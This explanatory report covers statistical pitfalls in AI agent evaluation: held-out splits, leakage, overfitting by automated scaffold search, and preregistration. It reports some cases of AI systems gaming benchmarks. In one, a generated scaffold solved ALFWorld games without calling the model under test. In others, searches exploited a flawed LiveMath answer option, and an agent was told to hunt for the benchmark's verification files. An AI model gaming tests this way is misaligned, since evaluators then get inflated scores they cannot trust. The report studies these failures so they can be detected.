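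The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, and an evaluation set with 20–30%. No item may belong to more than one set. If a benchmark comes without a split, evaluators should make their own and record how they allocated the items.

In a footnote, the Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a very large number of items doesn't need to put 70–80% of them in the tuning set. Absolute size matters just as much for the evaluation set. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with a quarter of 1,000 tasks, but about 16 points with a quarter of 40 tasks. The guidance also formally excludes evaluations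 of agents, although the Network says that many of its practices apply to them. The percentages are least reliable for agent benchmarks because these are often small.

The Network refers readers to the British AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol for more detail on the three-way split. The institute's published summary of its checklist gives no sizes for the three sets. The institute asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, properly handle differences between tuning and test tasks, and prevent information from leaking between them. Researchers also report negative results, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

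NIST accepted comments on its draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026, and asked which of the draft's practices were established and which were emerging. The Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July.

### How little 25 held-out tasks can show

Take a benchmark of 100 tasks, split 75/25 in line with the Network's percentages, and a configuration with a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of the held-out score is

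√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 10 percentage points.

For the 75 development tasks it is 5.8 points. The two sets contain different tasks, so their errors are independent and the variances add up. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is therefore

√(10² + 5.8²) = 11.5 percentage points.

Suppose the team scores 60% on the development tasks and 45% on the held-out tasks. The difference looks like overfitting, but a gap of 15 points or more in that direction would occur by chance about one time in ten without any. To keep false alarms to 5%, the team would have to ignore every gap below 19 points. With that rule, it would detect overfitting as follows:

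| True overfitting | Chance of detection, 75 + 25 tasks | Chance of detection, 750 + 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | 39% |
| 10 points | 22% | 86% |
| 20 points | 53% | Nearly certain |
| 30 points | 83% | Nearly certain |

Choosing the best of twenty equally good configurations on 75 tasks would inflate the score by about 11 points if the scores were independent, and by less if they were correlated. With a split of this size, that inflation would usually not be statistically significant, so the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that a team did not overfit. METR's other warning sign, different kinds of failures on the two sets, may be more useful when there are few tasks.

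A small held-out set is mainly useful because it gives a score that the revisions haven't inflated. But the development score rests on three times as many tasks, so it will typically be closer to the truth if it is inflated by less than about 8 points. Evaluators can't know the inflation in advance, but they can calculate the standard error of the held-out score and allow for it.

Some scoring methods magnify the noise. METR's example protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get L. The model's time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can handle, is 4ᴸ minutes. If a level has only two held-out tasks, each run once, one more success adds 0.5 to L and doubles the horizon. METR acknowledged that its suite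 had few difficult tasks, so an evaluator who splits a similar suite should divide each level separately and check how many tasks remain in each.

Running the held-out tasks several times reduces the standard error only modestly. In the earlier server example, a third of the variance came from chance differences between runs. If the share is the same here, five runs of each of the 25 tasks would reduce the standard error from 10 points to 8.6. No number of runs would bring it below 8.2, because the remaining error comes from which tasks are in the set.

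When NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, generalised linear mixed models quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques in many cases. Mixed models can estimate differences between questions and between AI models together. A team with results from one AI model on 25 tasks has much less data for fitting a mixed model.

### Larger held-out shares, rotating folds and new tasks

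The simplest remedy is to hold out more of the 100 tasks. The cost is that the team sees fewer kinds of failure while it can still fix them. The last column below gives the chance that a fault affecting one task in twenty appears at least once among the development tasks:

| Development / held-out tasks | Standard error, held-out score | Standard error, gap | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
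| 80 / 20 | 11.2 points | 12.5 points | 98% |
| 75 / 25 | 10.0 points | 11.5 points | 98% |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points | 92% |
| 25 / 75 | 5.8 points | 11.5 points | 72% |

An even split measures the gap most precisely, while a larger held-out share always makes the final score more precise. Whether that added precision justifies having fewer development tasks depends on how many rare faults there are. Suppose ten separate faults each spoil a different 5% of the tasks, and the team fixes any fault it sees once. Unseen faults would then lower the score by about 1 point on average with 75 development tasks, 4 with 50, and 14 with 25. Under these assumptions, moving from 75/25 to 50/50 lowers the expected final score by about 3 points and its standard error by a similar amount. That is a reasonable trade for a team worried about overestimating the model, but a safety evaluator who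 mainly fears underestimating it might keep the larger development set.

Having more tasks is better than either choice. Reducing the standard error of the gap to 5 points would take 400 tasks with an even split and about 530 with a 75/25 split.

Cross-validation lets a team use every task for both development and held-out testing. The team divides the 100 tasks into four groups of 25. It runs the whole elicitation on three groups, scores the result on the fourth, and then starts again from the original configuration with a different group held out. After four rounds, every task has one held-out result, and the average has a standard error of roughly 5 points, compared with 10 for a single group.

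The average describes the elicitation procedure rather than any one configuration, because each round produces its own. Each round must also start without anything learned in earlier rounds. Someone can clear a program's memory and files, but an engineer who read the mail-server transcripts in the first round can't forget them in the second, so human teams would need different engineers for each round. Rotation therefore suits automated searches, though it takes about four times the resources of a single search. If one team carries its improvements from round to round, it will have tuned on all 100 tasks by the end.

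New tasks, written after the freeze, can't have influenced the configuration. Similarly, when METR measured how much its own elicitation had improved models' performance, it used new tasks separate from its main suite, because the main suite had informed its work on scaffolds. But METR noted that it might have selected tasks whose difficulty suited the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the effect of elicitation. New tasks can differ from old ones in other ways too, as Recht and colleagues found with their new photographs.

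Running the starting configuration on both sets helps distinguish overfitting from a change in difficulty. Suppose the server team's starting configuration repairs 40% of the old machines and 30% of the new ones, while the final configuration repairs 54% and 43%. The final configuration scores 11 points lower on the new machines, but the revisions still improved the score by 13 points there, compared with 14 on the old machines, so harder machines explain most of the drop. These differences are also noisy with 25 or 50 new machines, but both configurations face the same machines, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

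### How different the held-out tasks must be

A held-out set can be completely separate from the development set and still be too similar to it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those used to develop it. They distinguish four levels of generality and, for 17 agent benchmarks, checked whether the held-out set suited the benchmark's level. The server examples are added here for illustration:

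| Intended generality | What to hold out | Server example | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More samples of the same kind | Other machines with the same kinds of fault | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Samples from different conditions | Machines with a redesigned operating system | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | Moving a database or setting up backups | 1 of 8 |
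| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | Booking travel or analysing sales | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose designers had only said they would create one. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level the designers intended, so individual classifications are open to dispute. The count dates from July 2024 and doesn't cover the many agent benchmarks published since.

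WebArena shows why the level matters. It contains 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and the programming site GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next best. STeP's developers had written policies for the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, the agent reached a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's web address, which would stop working if the site changed the format of its profile addresses.

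Holding out a random quarter of WebArena's tasks probably wouldn't have exposed this. Several Reddit tasks involve visiting a user's profile, so some would probably have fallen on each side of the split, and the same trick would have worked on both. Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP would have done far worse on unfamiliar websites, where its policies wouldn't apply, but they didn't test this. They don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating, because the developers wanted to combine policies for tasks known in advance. The score is misleading only if it is taken as a measure of how well an agent can use the web in general.

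METR's classification of failures depends on the same distinction. A failure is spurious only if a fix that works for one kind of task would work for nearly all others. It is a tradeoff if the fix might cause problems elsewhere. The server team's advice to check the mail log first is probably a tradeoff, but testing it on new machines with the same share of mail servers wouldn't show that. The team would need to test it on machines where email is irrelevant.

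How the held-out tasks should differ from the development tasks therefore depends on what the team wants to claim. New machines with the same kinds of fault are enough to support a claim that the model can repair such faults, but a claim that it could run a company's servers unsupervised needs held-out jobs unlike any in the development set. As the two sets become less alike, a lower score on the held-out tasks is weaker evidence of overfitting, because those tasks may simply be harder, so the comparison with the starting configuration matters more.

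### How the separation fails

Near-duplicate tasks are easy to miss. Suppose a script generated the 100 server tasks from 20 templates, with five tasks per template that differ only in names and passwords. If the team holds out 25 tasks at random, almost every one will have a near-copy in the development set, and an engineer who solves that copy has practically solved the held-out task.

The remedy is to hold out whole templates, here five of the twenty, but it reduces precision. If results within a template have a correlation of ρ, and each template supplies m tasks, the standard error grows by a factor of

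√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With five tasks per template and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for the 25 held-out tasks rises by a factor of 1.7, from 10 points to 17. Splitting the tasks at random would have given the same false precision as treating 25 machines from five templates as 25 separate tests.

Held-out material can also enter the scaffold. Many scaffolds include worked examples in the prompt, and an engineer may take these from the benchmark. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project found that benchmark examples had leaked in this way into a scaffold for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If the server team put a solved held-out machine in its prompt, the model could copy the commands. The same risk arises when an agent reads notes it stored during an earlier run, or when a coding agent has access to the folder that contains the held-out results. Kapoor and colleagues consider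 such overfitting more serious than the presence of test tasks in a model's training data, because a developer can program the answers directly into the agent, and a table of stored answers could in principle score 100% on many benchmarks.

Before the final run, a team can search its prompts, examples and stored notes for text from the held-out tasks. Whoever does the search will see those tasks, so it has to be someone who isn't revising the configuration.

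Repeatedly scoring configurations on a small held-out set and reporting the best result quickly inflates the reported score. Suppose a team scores five configurations on 25 held-out tasks and reports the highest score. If each configuration has a true success rate of 50% and the scores are independent, the reported score will be about 11.6 points too high on average. Choosing the best of twenty such configurations on the 75 development tasks would inflate the score slightly less, by 10.8 points.

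The count should also carry over from one project to the next. Evaluators who read the failed test runs, as METR asks, may later improve the scaffold for the next model. If they reuse the test set, they will score a scaffold that they revised after reading transcripts from that same set. To avoid this, they need new tasks, as in METR's study of its own elicitation, or a separate team to do the final scoring.

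Splitting the tasks doesn't protect against a model that has already seen the answers. If training data included solutions to a whole public benchmark, the development and held-out scores would both be too high, and the gap between them could still be zero. METR tells evaluators to look for more direct evidence than a high score, such as long word-for-word quotations of existing solutions, or a program that works on the first attempt when the task normally takes several rounds of debugging. If the evidence suggests that memorisation raised the score significantly, the evaluators exclude the task and reweight the others. A model with internet access can also look up the answers while it works, so the Network recommends switching off access unless the task needs it.

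Keeping held-out tasks secret reduces these risks but makes the split harder to check. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists test sets at risk of contamination among the things evaluators may decide to withhold. If they do, readers can't see whether the held-out tasks were near-copies of the development tasks, or whether they were suitable for testing the claim.

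An independent body can hold the tasks instead. NIST set up a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that tests submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. NIST aims to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. Such a body can check for duplicates and count how often each developer submits a model. The count is necessary even if nobody outside the body sees the tasks, because developers can still revise their configurations in response to the scores.

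## What automated scaffold search shows about gains on new tasks

Programs that revise scaffolds automatically are useful for studying overfitting. They log every candidate, including failures that an engineer might forget, and researchers set the number of rounds before the search begins. Researchers can also deny the program any access to the held-out tasks, then score both the starting scaffold and the chosen one on them. In several studies from 2026, much of the gain on the development tasks did not carry over to the held-out tasks.

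### How much of the gain reappears

Wang and colleagues split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for development, 10 for validation and 34 held out. They used the search method from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, starting from a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. The search ran for five rounds with each of three models and could see which development tasks passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers chose a version by its validation score and compared it with the starting scaffold on the held-out tasks, averaging two runs:

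| Model | Starting scaffold | Revised scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 points |

When they doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6, the change was −0.3 points.

With 34 tasks run twice, one extra success adds 1.5 points to the score, so no model gained or lost more than about one success. But if the noise has the same make-up as in the server example, the standard error is about 7 points for each change and about 4 for their average. A true average gain of ten points is therefore unlikely, but a gain of five remains plausible.

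The search may have found little improvement in the first place, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as severe overfitting. When they used all 89 tasks for both the search and the scoring, the average success rate per attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. They suggest that a scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

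A larger held-out set gives a clearer answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, took 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified for development and held out the other 450. Their search method differs from *Agentic Harness Engineering* in three ways. It bans edits that name a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. After each failure, it asks the agent where the scaffold got in its way, and keeps only complaints that the transcript supports. It also revises tools and written guidance separately before merging them. With GPT-5.4 in every role, the starting scaffold solved 54.0% of the development tasks and 51.6% of the held-out tasks. The searches improved on those scores as follows:

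| Search method | Rounds | Gain, 50 development tasks | Gain, 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | 20 | 9.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 2 | 8.0 points | 6.8 points |
| Ban and agent's complaints | 12 | 12.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Ban, complaints and separate revision | 5 | 12.0 points | 8.8 points |

The last two versions had the same development score, 66.0%, but their held-out scores differed by 4.6 points. The number of rounds did not predict held-out performance either, since the search with the most rounds had the smallest held-out gain.

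The standard error of a difference on 450 tasks is about 2.3 points if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The full method's gain of 8.8 points is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the 3.1-point gain from *Agentic Harness Engineering* could be. Each row describes a single chosen scaffold, and a second search with the same method might have produced a different one. The table is therefore better evidence about these four scaffolds than about the ranking of the methods.

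The final scaffold also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the search. It raised the model's score from 70.2% to 73.6% on the held-out tasks and from 68.0% to 76.0% on the 50 development tasks. Some of the scaffold's fit to the development tasks may have carried over to the new model, although the difference between the two gains amounts to only two or three development tasks.

Ding and colleagues made the same comparison across more benchmarks. Excluding ALFWorld, a household simulation that had its own problems, the held-out gain was smaller than the development gain in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in eight. In four settings, the revised scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the researchers chose each scaffold for its high development score.

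### Repairs that stay with their task

The text of the revisions helps to explain why gains shrink. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, compared three methods for improving an agent based on GPT-5.5. GEPA rewrites only the prompt, Meta-Harness edits the scaffold's code, and RELAI-VCL can edit both but rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Each method could run the agent 200 times on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added ten new tasks and reported scores on all 22 together. Subtracting the results on the original 12 gives the scores on the new tasks alone:

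| Method | 12 development tasks | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 62.5% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% |

All three researchers work for RELAI, the company behind RELAI-VCL, and they report that it led at every stage. But Meta-Harness was slightly ahead on the new tasks alone. The agent attempted each task twice, so the last column comes from 20 attempts per method, and the difference between 65% and 70% is one success. The study also included a second round of revision, but all 22 tasks were development tasks by then, so the final scores from that round don't measure performance on new tasks.

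With so few attempts, the revisions are more informative than the scores. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, including three lessons named after particular tasks. One lesson, from a web-server task, gave the folder where the required file should go. Like the server team's advice about the mail log, it could help with little beyond the task it came from. Meta-Harness instead made the scaffold better at recognising when a command had finished, which matters in almost any command-line task.

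RELAI-VCL's changes are harder to classify. None of them named a specific task, but one required the agent to look for the task's verification files and run checks before finishing. That could help on new tasks from the same benchmark whenever the agent can access those files. An agent repairing a real server would have no grading script to find, so success on more Terminal-Bench tasks can't establish that the change is useful elsewhere.

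In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured repair and generalisation separately. They gave each model tasks that it had already failed three times. After failing again, the model wrote a lesson for its memory, instructions or scaffold without seeing the grader's verdict. It then retried the failed task, and the researchers tested it at intervals on a fixed held-out set. They used ten models and four environments, covering household chores, customer service, shopping and web navigation.

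The agents repaired some failures but seldom improved on new tasks. In web navigation, they repaired 3.5% to 15.4% of their failures, but most finished with a held-out score no higher than at the start. One Qwen model repaired 11.1% of its failures on a copy of Reddit, but its held-out successes fell from 15 to 13 out of 27. A two-task change means little by itself, but the same pattern appeared across most models and environments. Exceptions included another Qwen model, whose average shopping score rose from 21.6% to 32.2%. Extending the household experiment to 800 previously failed tasks did not produce sustained gains.

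People who checked the lessons against the transcripts found that between 25% and 53% misidentified the cause of the failure, depending on the model, method and environment. One agent looking for a statue and a lamp spent 20 of its 30 steps opening drawers that contained neither, then recorded its exhaustive search as a successful strategy.

Using only correct lessons didn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that a person had verified as correct, the repair rate rose in all five set-ups they tested, but in four of them the final held-out score was still no better than with no lessons. The verified lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task. A correct diagnosis in an elicitation log is therefore weak evidence that the resulting change will help on other tasks.

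Agents that learned from their successful runs improved more on held-out tasks than agents that learned from failures, even when the failures came with the grader's feedback. The comparison is confounded because the successful runs came from different, easier tasks. The result still gives evaluators a reason to read some successful transcripts as well as the failures.

### Gains from extra attempts

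A revised scaffold can also score higher because it uses more computation. For example, it might have the model answer five times and take the most common answer, while the original scaffold had it answer once. The gain may well carry over to new tasks, but an evaluator could have got it from the original scaffold without any search.

The equal-budget comparison by Wang and colleagues on Terminal-Bench 2.1 tested this. Besides repeated sampling, retrying with a summary and revising one scaffold for all tasks, it included revising the scaffold separately for each task. Every method had five attempts per task, and the table shows average scores for the three models:

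| Method | Without test results | With test results, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Retrying with a summary | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, repeated sampling relied on the model to pick the best of its independent attempts, while the other methods reported their last attempt or used their last scaffold. Revising one scaffold for all tasks brought no improvement over a single attempt with the starting scaffold, which scored 68.2%. With test results, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Under that rule, repeated sampling and retrying, which both kept the starting scaffold, beat the search for one better scaffold.

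The paper also compares 82.0% for repeated sampling with 69.7% for the revised scaffold, which exaggerates the difference. The first figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes the tests, while the second is an average over single attempts. When both are scored the same way, the gap is 3 points, or fewer than three of the 89 tasks. That gap shows no advantage for revising the scaffold but is too small to show that revision is worse.

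Searching for a better scaffold could still be worthwhile, because repeated sampling needs several attempts at every new task, while an improved scaffold might need only one. This holds only if the improvement carries over to new tasks, and the improvement did not carry over in the held-out test by Wang and colleagues.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues developed a method, Harness-Delta Attribution, that estimates how much of a gain comes from overfitting and how much from extra computation. It requires four scores on the development tasks:

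- S(start), the score of the starting scaffold;
- S(start, matched), its score with as much computation as the final scaffold uses;
- S(final), the score of the final scaffold;
- S(final, neutral), its score after someone disables the benchmark-specific shortcuts.

The three parts of the gain are then

overfitting: O = S(final) − S(final, neutral)

extra computation: T = S(start, matched) − S(start)

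remainder: G = S(final, neutral) − S(start, matched).

Adding them gives S(final) − S(start), the total gain. An AI agent looks for shortcuts in the code and prompts, such as stored answers, and proposes the smallest change that would disable each one. It also proposes how to match the computation, and a person reviews both proposals. If the total gain is not statistically significant, the researchers don't divide it.

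In one search on SWE-bench Verified, a small Qwen model solved 13 more of the 48 development tasks with the final scaffold than with the starting one. The final scaffold displayed a warning whenever the model's changes added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful repairs in the development set were usually short. With that warning disabled, the model solved three fewer tasks, so O is three. The final scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the starting one. When the starting scaffold was given three attempts per task instead of two, the model solved three more tasks, so T is three. The remaining seven tasks are G, and they came partly from a message that told the model when an editing command had changed nothing.

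Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, using Meta-Harness, *Agentic Harness Engineering* and SkillOpt, which revises only a file of written instructions. In 21 of the 25, the gain was significant. On average, they attributed 54% of it to overfitting and 14% to extra computation, leaving 32%. Those averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
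|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 gains and almost all the overfitting. Overfitting makes up, on average, about 3% of each of the other eight. The 54% figure therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose.

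CREATE rewards a large set of varied answers, so calling the model more often raises the score directly. Meta-Harness produced a scaffold that made 20 calls per question. With one model, the starting scaffold beat the revised one when given the same amount of computation.

The large remainder on SWE-bench Verified is encouraging, but it doesn't measure real improvement. In two of the five settings, the method attributed the whole gain to the remainder, yet the revised scaffold did worse than the original on 50 held-out tasks. Those gains were only four and six tasks out of 48. If the analyst finds no shortcut to disable, any luck in the winning score stays in the remainder. Ding and colleagues therefore call G an upper limit on improvement that generalises.

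The significance test doesn't remove this luck, because it compares the winner with the starting scaffold on the same tasks used to pick the winner. It also doesn't test the parts separately. In the example, O and T were each a difference of three tasks, which could arise by chance.

### Shortcuts that also work on held-out tasks

A held-out score may not reveal overfitting if a shortcut found on the development tasks also works on the held-out tasks. In ALFWorld, an agent reads a description of a room and chooses text commands to do a chore, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold for a very small Qwen model. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503, with the new code listing the likely locations of 47 kinds of object and the steps for each chore. The revised scaffold completed all 50 development games without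 ever calling the Qwen model.

This program also completed 93.3% of the 120 held-out games. The score gave no information about the model it was supposed to measure, even though the usual reading would be that almost all of the gain had carried over to new tasks.

Most of the 120 held-out games differed from the development games in chore or room: 75 involved three kinds of chore that were missing from the development set, and another 20 took place in bedrooms, which were also missing. The scaffold still included a rule for cooling objects in the fridge, which no development game required. The benchmark has been public for years, and Claude Opus 4.8 probably drew on training data about it when writing the scaffold.

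Zhao and colleagues' results on household tasks in ALFWorld fit this explanation. Their agents had to write their own lessons without help from a stronger model, and held-out scores hardly improved. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies differ in other ways, including whether the reviser could see the grader's results.

The LiveMath benchmark has a flaw in some of its multiple-choice questions, which include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 development questions and 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and it is correct every time. All three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code to select the option, and the other two methods wrote instructions to choose it.

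With the smallest Qwen model, Meta-Harness's scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included this option, but only 22 (31%) of the other 71. Scoring the two kinds of question separately exposed the shortcut, which no random split could have done. For ALFWorld, an evaluator could have counted the calls to the model, or replaced the model with one that chose commands at random and seen that the score did not change.

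Choosing a scaffold by its validation score has the same limitation. In 16 settings with Meta-Harness, Ding and colleagues compared the candidate with the best development score to the one with the best validation score. Choosing by validation score raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified. It added only 0.8 points on LiveMath, where the validation questions had the same flaw, and slightly lowered the score on CREATE. Across all 16 settings, it improved the held-out result in ten and made it worse in six.

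Part of this inconsistency is probably noise, since the validation sets had between 18 and 80 tasks. The search also had access to each candidate's total validation score while writing new ones, so the validation set could affect which candidates were written as well as which one was chosen. Ding and colleagues add that in 14 of the 16 settings, the held-out gain was still smaller than the best candidate's development gain. That comparison is too demanding a test of validation, because selection had inflated the development gain, and no other way of choosing a candidate could make that inflation carry over to held-out tasks.

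### When adaptation is the point

Fitting a scaffold to one task is sometimes acceptable. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person. Agents could take up to 2,000 actions per game. In one condition the scaffold stayed fixed, and in the other the agent could rewrite its memory, instructions and tools as it played.

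Rewriting the scaffold raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, a relative gain of 79%, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of 81%. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could rewrite only its memory. When it could also write tools, it made one to compare the symbols exactly and cleared all six levels in 256 actions. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the relative gains were smaller, 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

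Each agent adapted to the same game on which it was scored, so the results don't show whether a scaffold written for one game would help in another. They do support a claim about learning, because each agent had to discover the rules through actions that counted towards its score. By contrast, when a team tunes a scaffold on development tasks and then reports its score on those tasks, the tuning doesn't count against the score.

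The contrast with ALFWorld shows how much the label "overfitting" depends on judgement. Ding and colleagues classified rules about the simulator, such as which appliance heats food, as benchmark-specific shortcuts, but in ARC-AGI-3, discovering such rules is the purpose of the game. An evaluator might accept a list of the simulator's appliances when testing whether a model can operate that simulator, but should not when testing whether it can plan. Ding and colleagues call their overfitting figure a lower limit because some shortcuts may escape detection, but this holds only if one agrees that everything they disabled was a shortcut.

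### From programs to human engineers

None of these studies tested human engineers, but there are reasons to expect similar problems. An engineer tuning a scaffold uses the same kinds of failed transcripts and scores as an automated search. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also biases the reported score upward, whether a person or a model wrote the candidates. An engineer who has worked with a public benchmark for years may put as much knowledge of it into a scaffold as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

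The size of the effect could still be very different for human teams. Most of the searches started from a bare scaffold and kept whatever scored highest, while an experienced team usually starts with a better scaffold and may reject a successful change because it looks like a trick. A program can apply a similar standard if instructed to. The ban on task-specific edits in *Harness Compass*, for example, requires the program to consider whether a change would still help with code it has never seen. With that ban alone, 6.8 of the 8.0 points gained on the development tasks carried over to the held-out tasks. Human teams could adopt the same rule, although these studies did not measure how well they would follow it.

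A direct test would give engineers and a search program the same starting scaffold, development tasks and number of candidates, then score both final scaffolds on several hundred held-out tasks. Each side would need several independent attempts. The engineers' attempts would be expensive because each would need engineers who hadn't seen the tasks.

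## Fixing the configuration before the results are seen

Holding tasks out protects a score only if the team finishes making its choices before it sees the held-out result. These choices include the configuration, how many runs to make, which tasks to exclude and which figure to report first. The team can fix some or all of them in advance.

Freezing a configuration means not changing it once final scoring begins. This removes the bias that comes from revising or choosing a configuration in response to the final results. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, applied one frozen protocol to 16 leaderboard runs. Each run used the same 555 tasks, with one attempt per task, a limit of 30 turns, and the same grading model and grading prompt. But a team can freeze a configuration without telling anyone, and can still choose the analysis after seeing the score.

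A team that preregisters its configuration also writes a dated record of the configuration, the analysis and the exclusion rules before it sees the results. If the team keeps to the record, this removes the bias from choosing a flattering analysis. Readers can compare the record with the report.

A team can preregister how it will choose a configuration without fixing the configuration itself, by setting an iteration budget, a stopping rule and a selection rule. It cannot then stop when a score happens to be high or change the criterion so that a favourite candidate wins. The development scores still have selection bias, so the reported score must come from held-out tasks.

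### Choices that an honest count misses

Suppose the server team freezes its configuration, runs it once on the 50 held-out machines and gets 56%. Its log accurately lists one configuration, one run and one analysis. But if the score had been below 50%, someone would have wondered whether the network was faulty, and the team would have rerun all the machines and reported the second score. With a true success rate of 50%, and a third of the variance due to run luck as in the earlier example, this habit adds about 0.9 points to the team's scores on average. The effect is small, but a count can't reveal it here because the team didn't do a second run.

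Choosing exclusions after seeing the results can also bias the score. A team that looks for faulty machines only after a disappointing score will find faults that lowered the score and miss those that raised it, such as a scoring script that accepts a half-repaired server.

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe this problem in psychology. They write φ for all the choices in an analysis, such as which data to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who fixes φ in advance calculates one result, T(y; φ), from the data y. A researcher who fishes for a result tries φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that researchers usually calculate a single result, T(y; φ(y)), with choices influenced by the data. Someone counting analyses would find one, just as if the researcher had fixed φ in advance.

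Gelman and Loken's examples include two studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy, who studied whether women wear red or pink when most fertile, compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Both teams found statistically significant results. Beall and Tracy said they had chosen their days in advance. Gelman and Loken argue that different data could have led each team to another choice that seemed just as natural, and they don't accuse either team of trying several versions.

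The American Statistical Association has said that valid conclusions require knowing at least how many analyses researchers conducted and which ones. Gelman (2016) agreed in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, but added that a valid p-value also depends on the analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different.

The combined effect of several such choices can be large. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was no real effect, so a test at the 5% level should have given a false positive 5% of the time. They then left some choices open. The middle column below adds rough equivalents from AI evaluation:

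| Choice left open | Equivalent for an evaluator | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to test, or their average | Success on the first attempt, or on any attempt | 9.5% |
| Whether to collect more data if the first test fails | Whether to run the tasks again | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | Whether to adjust for task difficulty | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | Whether to drop a category of tasks | 12.6% |
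| All four | All four | 60.7% |

The simulated researchers tried every analysis and needed only one to succeed. A researcher who runs only one analysis has the same false-positive rate if the data always suggest a good reason to pick an analysis that succeeds, whenever one exists.

Simmons and colleagues also considered correcting for the number of choices, but rejected the idea because it is unclear which choices contributed to a given finding, and without an agreed rule, how to correct becomes one more choice. They recommend disclosure instead. Researchers should decide before collecting data when they will stop, and if they exclude observations, they should also report the result with those observations included.

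### Registering before and after elicitation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines preregistration, in the glossary of its July 2026 guidance, as researchers agreeing on their approach and objectives before they collect data. In an AI evaluation, this means documenting, reviewing, revising and approving the experiments and draft reports of the results "before starting to onboard the model to be tested". The Network considers this best practice.

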